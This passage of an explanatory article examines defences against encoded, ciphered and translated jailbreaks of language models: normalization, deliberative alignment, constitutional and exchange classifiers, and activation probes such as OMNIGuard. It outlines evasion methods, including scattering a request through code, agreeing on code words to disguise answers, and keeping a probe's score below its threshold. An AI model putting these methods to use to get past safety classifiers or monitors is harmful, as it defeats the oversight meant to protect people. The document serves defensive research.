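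In a hypothetical example, one use in 10,000 is an attack and each successful attack costs at least $1,000. If half of the attacks succeed, the expected loss is at least 5 cents per use. If normalizing the input lowers the success rate to 10%, that minimum falls to 1 cent. The reduction may be well worth having for a common, moderate harm, but a 10% success rate could still be unacceptable for a catastrophic one.

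### Rejecting what the guard can't read

A developer could also reject all input that isn't readable. This worked well for the web server that accepted overlong slashes, because no legitimate user needed them. Glukhov and colleagues describe the extreme version for language models, in which users can choose only from prompts the developer has approved in advance. That would stop ciphers but turn the model into something like a large lookup table.

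A milder rule would reject only text that looks encoded, and its effects depend on how the guard detects encoding. The filter by Zychlinski and Kainan becomes much worse at telling encoded English from ordinary text when the ordinary text is in Chinese or Arabic, because tokenizers divide those languages into short pieces, as they do encoded text. To fix this, they add the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model trained mainly on English. This tokenizer breaks most Chinese and Arabic characters into several meaningless tokens, which the filter can use to recognize the script. For example, the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") become six tokens.

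This fix only identifies text in other scripts, so the filter might still mistake Somali, Zulu or Hindi written in Latin letters for ciphers. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test such languages, or ciphers in Chinese or Arabic, so the filter's rates of false alarms and missed attacks on them are unknown.

Strict rejection would probably most harm people who write in low-resource languages, mix languages or type their language in a different script. It would also stop programmers from asking about encoded data, but a programmer can usually decode the data and try again, while someone who knows only Somali can't restate the question in English. A blocked message may be about safety, such as a question about what to do after smelling gas. Amer and colleagues argue that guards in general can cause harm when they block harmless text, because they may withhold warnings and remedies.

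Zhang and colleagues point out in the homoglyph study that developers can't know how serious these drawbacks are if they test a guard for false alarms only on plain text. Erziev also doubts that blocking most of Unicode is a solution.

The best rule depends on the application. An English-language form for booking a meeting room can safely reject Base64 and invisible tag characters, because no honest user needs them there. A general assistant with users worldwide has to accept a lot of text that a small guard model can barely interpret.

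### Which forms of input meet the conditions?

The first three conditions depend on the input form. The last column of the table assumes that the application gives the model the normalized text wherever practical.

| Input form | Can developers list it in advance? | Is there one definite decoding? | Does the model use the checked text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width and mathematical letters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
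| Invisible tag characters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-width characters | Yes | Not where a language needs them | Yes |
| Homoglyphs | Mostly | Only if the intended script is clear | Yes |
| Base64 | Yes | Yes, once a program finds it | Not if the task needs the encoded text |
| Caesar cipher | Yes | Usually, after trying 25 shifts | Yes |
| Leetspeak | Partly | No, since digits may be real digits | Only with damage to ordinary numbers |
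| Cipher taught in the prompt | No | Only by following the prompt | No |
| Strong encryption, opened with a tool | Partly | Yes, with the key | Only if the application checks tool results |
| Another language | Mostly | No, since translations differ | Only with the translator's errors |
| Restatement as mathematics | No | No | No |

The forms at the top are closest to the web's problems because they follow published tables and a program can reverse them without understanding the text. Further down, normalization increasingly needs a model to interpret the text, and that model can make mistakes or follow an attacker's instructions.

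No form fully meets the fourth condition, because a guard can miss harm even in plain text. In tests by Yang and colleagues, LlamaGuard missed nearly one in five harmful requests in plain English, and even a perfect decoder would not have helped with those.

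## Can training or later checks do what input normalization cannot?

Normalization needs a decoder for every input form that might arrive. A developer can avoid this by applying checks after the model has worked out what a text means. If a model reads both "Open the blue door" and "Bcra gur oyhr qbbe" as the same command, one rule about that command covers both, along with any new cipher the model reads the same way. Such a check also doesn't depend on a prediction of how the main model will interpret a strange string, because the model has already interpreted it.

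The developer can train the model to think about a request before answering, check the answer as the model writes it, or look for signs of harm in the model's activations. In the formula h = r × a, all three are meant to lower a, the chance of a harmful answer once the model has recovered the request. They can do little when the model fails to recover the request, but in that case the model can't give much harmful help anyway.

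### Reasoning about the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to think about OpenAI's safety policies before answering. Earlier methods used the policies only to label good and bad answers, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels. In deliberative alignment, the model first learns the rules directly from examples of reasoning about the policy, and reinforcement learning then improves how it applies them. OpenAI later used much the same two stages for GPT-5.

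The announcement's main example is a ROT13 request for a way to take payments that the police couldn't trace. The prompt includes an instruction not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request letter by letter, identifies the user's aim of avoiding the police, and compares this with the policy on helping people break the law. It then classifies the request as an attempt to trick it, and refuses.

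When o1 starts its answer, its reasoning already contains the request in plain English, the form that most safety training uses. A monitor can also read the decoded request in that reasoning, but has no decoded copy to read when a model deciphers a message silently.

One example can't show how often this works. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than earlier models at refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. It also reports strong generalization to safety scenarios unlike those in training, but the announcement gives no figures for encoded or translated requests. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi points out that the jailbreaks in these tests were designed for models without this training. Attackers who know that a model reasons about its policies can try to mislead that reasoning.

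In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained two versions each of the open Llama-3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones. One version learned to give a short refusal to harmful requests, and the other learned to reason through several steps before responding. The table shows how often each version gave a harmful answer to plain requests and to four attacks that were not in the training data.

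| Attack | 8B: short refusals | 8B: reasoning | 70B: short refusals | 70B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak prompts from the internet | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| SelfCipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Request put in the past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

Reasoning helped against every attack and completely stopped SelfCipher. But SelfCipher, a condition from the CipherChat study, contains no enciphered text. The prompt refers to communicating in cipher, while the request and the harmful examples are in ordinary language. The result is good evidence that reasoning protects these models from that framing, but it doesn't show whether they would refuse a request they had to decode.

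The models with short refusals were also unusually weak. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had Meta's safety training, gave no harmful answers under SelfCipher even before Wang, Qin and colleagues trained it to reason. Their training reduced its harmful answers from 21% to 6% for past-tense requests, but only from 32% to 26% for persuasion. With two methods that alter a model's internal representations, the rates of harmful answers were 2% for past-tense requests and 2% to 4% for persuasion.

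The researchers argue that models trained on short refusals have the knowledge to refuse unfamiliar attacks but fail to use it. As evidence, they sampled many answers to each request and counted the attack as a failure if any answer was safe. With 64 answers per request, SelfCipher's success rate on the smaller model fell from 58% to 16.5%.

This is weak evidence, because random variation between answers can produce such a fall by itself. If each answer is independently harmful with probability p, the chance that all N answers are harmful is p^N. With p = 0.95 and N = 64, that chance is less than 4%, so a model that gives harmful answers 95% of the time would look almost perfectly safe by this measure.

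The reasoning version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 92% on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, and the original scored 95%. XSTest uses plain requests, so it does not measure how the model responds to harmless text in a cipher.

### Limits of learned reasoning

The quality of the example reasoning matters. The results in the table are for examples written by GPT-4o. When Wang, Qin and colleagues used a smaller open reasoning model to write them instead, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 18% of plain requests and 26.5% of SelfCipher requests. More detailed guidelines for the examples reduced these rates to 2% and 4.5%.

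In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) examined this problem with seven "teacher" models, which wrote the reasoning, and six "student" models, which learned from it. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The students also kept some unsafe behavior from before the training. Their activations were closer to those of the original model when they gave a harmful answer than when they gave a safe one.

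Many of these failures were inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers per request, a substantial share of the requests that had drawn a harmful answer got a safe one more than half the time. Choosing the answer whose activations were least like the original model's cut the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. But it also lowered scores by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on exam questions, and the model had to write eight answers instead of one.

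The student models had at most 14 billion parameters and learned from another model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI's models learned from reasoning by a model of their own kind. The results may therefore not apply to o1. They also combine encoded requests with other attacks.

Reasoning can make ciphers more dangerous if the model uses it only for deciphering, as the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested. Safety reasoning helps only if it lowers a by more than better deciphering raises r. Safety reasoning also makes the model write extra tokens for harmless requests.

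Other languages raise a further difficulty, because reasoning models often learn to reason in the language of the prompt. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* points out that a model trained only on English safety reasoning may have to reproduce it in another language. The post recommends translating the reasoning as well as the prompts. It suggests this may even improve safety in English by making the model less dependent on English phrasing, but presents that explanation as an interpretation, not a proof. If the post is right, English safety reasoning may carry over better to ciphers than to other languages, because a model that deciphers ROT13 ends up with English text, while one that reads a Swahili request may go on reasoning in Swahili.

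### Checking answers

A check on the answer doesn't depend on how the request was encoded. If someone sends a request in an unknown cipher and the model replies in plain English, an output classifier only has to classify plain English.

Anthropic trained the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* on artificial data. Its researchers wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden subjects, and a language model generated requests and answers for each. On chemical weapons, for example, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. To add variety, the researchers translated and paraphrased the generated examples and combined them with known jailbreaks. The output classifier scores the answer at every token, and the system stops the answer when the score passes a threshold.

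To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a subject. It offered up to $15,000 for one that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. One report seemed to succeed, but only because an error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

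That version refused too many harmless requests. A later one, designed to block information about chemical weapons, refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

### When the answer is encoded too

A user can also ask for the answer in code. Anthropic trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two ways attackers got around the first system. They scattered pieces of a request through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and asked the model to put them together. They also disguised the answer. For example, a user and the model might agree to call certain chemicals "food flavorings", and an output classifier without access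 to the agreement would treat the answer as a recipe. Base64 output is less of a problem because a classifier can decode it without seeing the request.

These disguises make the model less capable. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This gap suggests that attackers may find other disguises that reduce capability less.

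Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then judges each part of the answer together with the request. The researchers found that the classifier could often recognize a scattered request once the model began to reassemble it, because the reassembled text looked like the ciphers the classifier had learned to block.

They tested four systems in turn. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers on more than five of eight questions. Cost is relative to the first system.

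| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

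Together, the three newer systems had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the first system. Eight is too few to rank the three against each other. The comparison with the first system is rough because the systems protected different Claude models and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Experts outside the reward program also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

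The testers chose their own methods, which makes this a harder test than a fixed list of encodings. But the reported totals don't show how many attacks used a cipher or another language, or how often those attacks succeeded. The tested classifiers cover only certain weapons, so they wouldn't stop a translated request about burglary.

The low refusal rates are averages over all traffic, so refusals of harmless ciphers could still be frequent. This is a reasonable concern for classifiers that have learned to block coded communication, because a child inventing a secret alphabet with the model's help is also setting up a code.

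### Checking activations during the answer

The fourth system begins with a probe, a very small classifier that uses activations the main model has already computed. At each token t, the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds the results to get a score z, which the function σ turns into a probability of harm. A single odd token could set off a false alarm, so training averages the score over the last 16 tokens:

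average score = (z_t + z_(t−1) + ... + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −2. The first token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score is (10 − 30)/16 = −1.25, which gives 22%.

The training also gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens. Without this weighting, when a conversation starts harmlessly and turns harmful later, the probe would learn to treat the harmless opening as suspicious. Because the probe keeps running while the model writes, it could also catch a request whose meaning appears in the activations only after the model starts deciphering it.

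Probes take very little compute to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe for a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. On roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe was nearly as good at stopping jailbreaks as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

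The probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the score for those exchanges is:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The external classifier still has to interpret the text on its own, so a low score from it could partly cancel a correct warning from the probe. An attack would also get through if the probe's score stayed too low to trigger the external classifier.

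### OMNIGuard on unfamiliar languages and ciphers

Verma and colleagues tested their activation-based guard, OMNIGuard, on languages and ciphers left out of its training. They rewrote 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful, in 52 other languages and 20 artificial forms. They trained the classifier on about half of the 73 versions. For comparison, they also retrained PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, on the same languages and forms.

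On the languages and forms left out, OMNIGuard's accuracy averaged 81.9% over seven collections, compared with 75.1% for the retrained PolyGuard. But five of the seven collections contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them.

| Collection, in languages and forms left out of training | OMNIGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Five collections of harmful requests (average) | 85.8% | 75.9% |
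| Toxicity Jigsaw | 72.8% | 74.1% |
| Toxic Text | 71.4% | 72.3% |

All of OMNIGuard's advantage comes from the collections without harmless text, and PolyGuard is slightly ahead on the other two. OMNIGuard may simply flag more text, harmful or harmless. If half of Toxicity Jigsaw is harmless and OMNIGuard catches 86% of the toxic half, its accuracy of 72.8% means it wrongly flags about 40% of the harmless half. The true figure may differ, because toxic comments are unlike harmful requests.

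The researchers also found that OMNIGuard could be fairly accurate on forms of input in which the main model could hardly tell a positive sentence from a negative one. They present this as a strength. But if the model can't read a cipher, the classifier may be flagging text because it looks enciphered, which would count as correct on a collection of harmful requests.

Another test used requests written as Python code. The classifier had trained only on plain English, and its accuracy on the code was about 50%, no better than guessing. With fewer than five examples of the new format, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. But the harmful requests and the harmless text came from different collections, so the examples may partly have taught it to tell the collections apart.

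OMNIGuard's version for images caught at least 98.8% of harmful requests drawn as rotated, mirrored or otherwise disguised text, but only 0.4% of those drawn as Base64. Its underlying model has 7 billion parameters and probably couldn't decode Base64 from a picture. Meta's Llama Guard for images flagged 98.8% of the same Base64 pictures. However, the collection seems to contain only harmful requests, so Llama Guard may flag any picture of Base64. For spoken requests, OMNIGuard's average accuracy was 93%.

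OMNIGuard took 0.04 seconds on a test where the fastest separate guard took 4.85 seconds, because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. A company that reaches a model only through its developer's service can't add such a guard, because it has no access to those activations. The few-shot correction by Aziz and colleagues also requires access to the model's activations, though it changes the model's response instead of screening the request.

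Anthropic is also developing monitors that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools underlie monitors the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough as a primary line of defense. In principle, they could show what a model had decoded from a cipher even if it never wrote the message out. To test this, researchers would have to try them on ciphers the model can read, with harmless messages for comparison.

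### Adding translated and encoded examples to training

Developers can also add translated or encoded examples to safety training. This is the obvious remedy for mismatched generalization, since it extends the training to more of the forms that a model can read. Encoded examples are easy to produce with a program, while translations take more work because native speakers have to check them. Both kinds have to include harmless messages, or the model may learn to refuse any message that is translated or encoded.

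Adding more training examples in the same form does not make up for a lack of variety. Wang, Qin and colleagues also trained their models on a smaller set of 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless requests. Training on the larger set instead reduced the 8B model's harmful answers to plain requests from 7.5% to 3.5%, but SelfCipher's success rate rose from 50% to 58%. In the tests on Tülu 3, later training stages improved the harm gap for homoglyphs only as much as they improved the gap for plain text.

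Training on examples in a new form helps with that form, as Yang and colleagues found when they fine-tuned LlamaGuard. But training on a list of forms has the same problem as writing a decoder for each, unless the training also helps with forms not on the list. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize* (2025) points out that researchers have tested most jailbreak defenses only in English, so there is little evidence on how far the benefit extends to other forms.

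### Which approaches have faced unfamiliar forms?

The table compares the published tests on input forms that were missing from training.

| Approach | Test on unfamiliar forms | Harmless text in those forms? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about the policy | SelfCipher, which has no enciphered text; a general claim for o1 | No | Extra tokens for every request |
| Exchange classifiers | Attacks that testers chose, not separated by form | Only as part of average traffic | Another model, though a probe reduces its use |
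| OMNIGuard | About half of 73 languages and artificial forms; requests written as code | Yes, in some collections | Very little, but needs access to activations |
| Encoded and translated training examples (Yang and colleagues) | None, since training and test used the same attacks | No | New data for each form |

OMNIGuard has had the most direct test, and it did worst when the new form of input was least like its training data. The classifier trained on dozens of languages and ciphers kept much of its accuracy on languages and ciphers outside that set, but the one trained only on plain English failed completely on code until it was given a few examples. OMNIGuard needs no decoder because it uses the main model's activations after the model has interpreted the text. The classifier still has to learn how harm appears in those activations, and that may differ between forms.

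A model that reasons in English may avoid this problem, because it turns each cipher into ordinary text before applying the policy. Exchange classifiers can also benefit from having ordinary text to check when the model answers in plain language. The hardest case for both is when a user asks for a reply in a new cipher and the model can work out that reply without first writing it in plain text. A probe might still detect the harm, but only if it has learned to recognize harm in that form.
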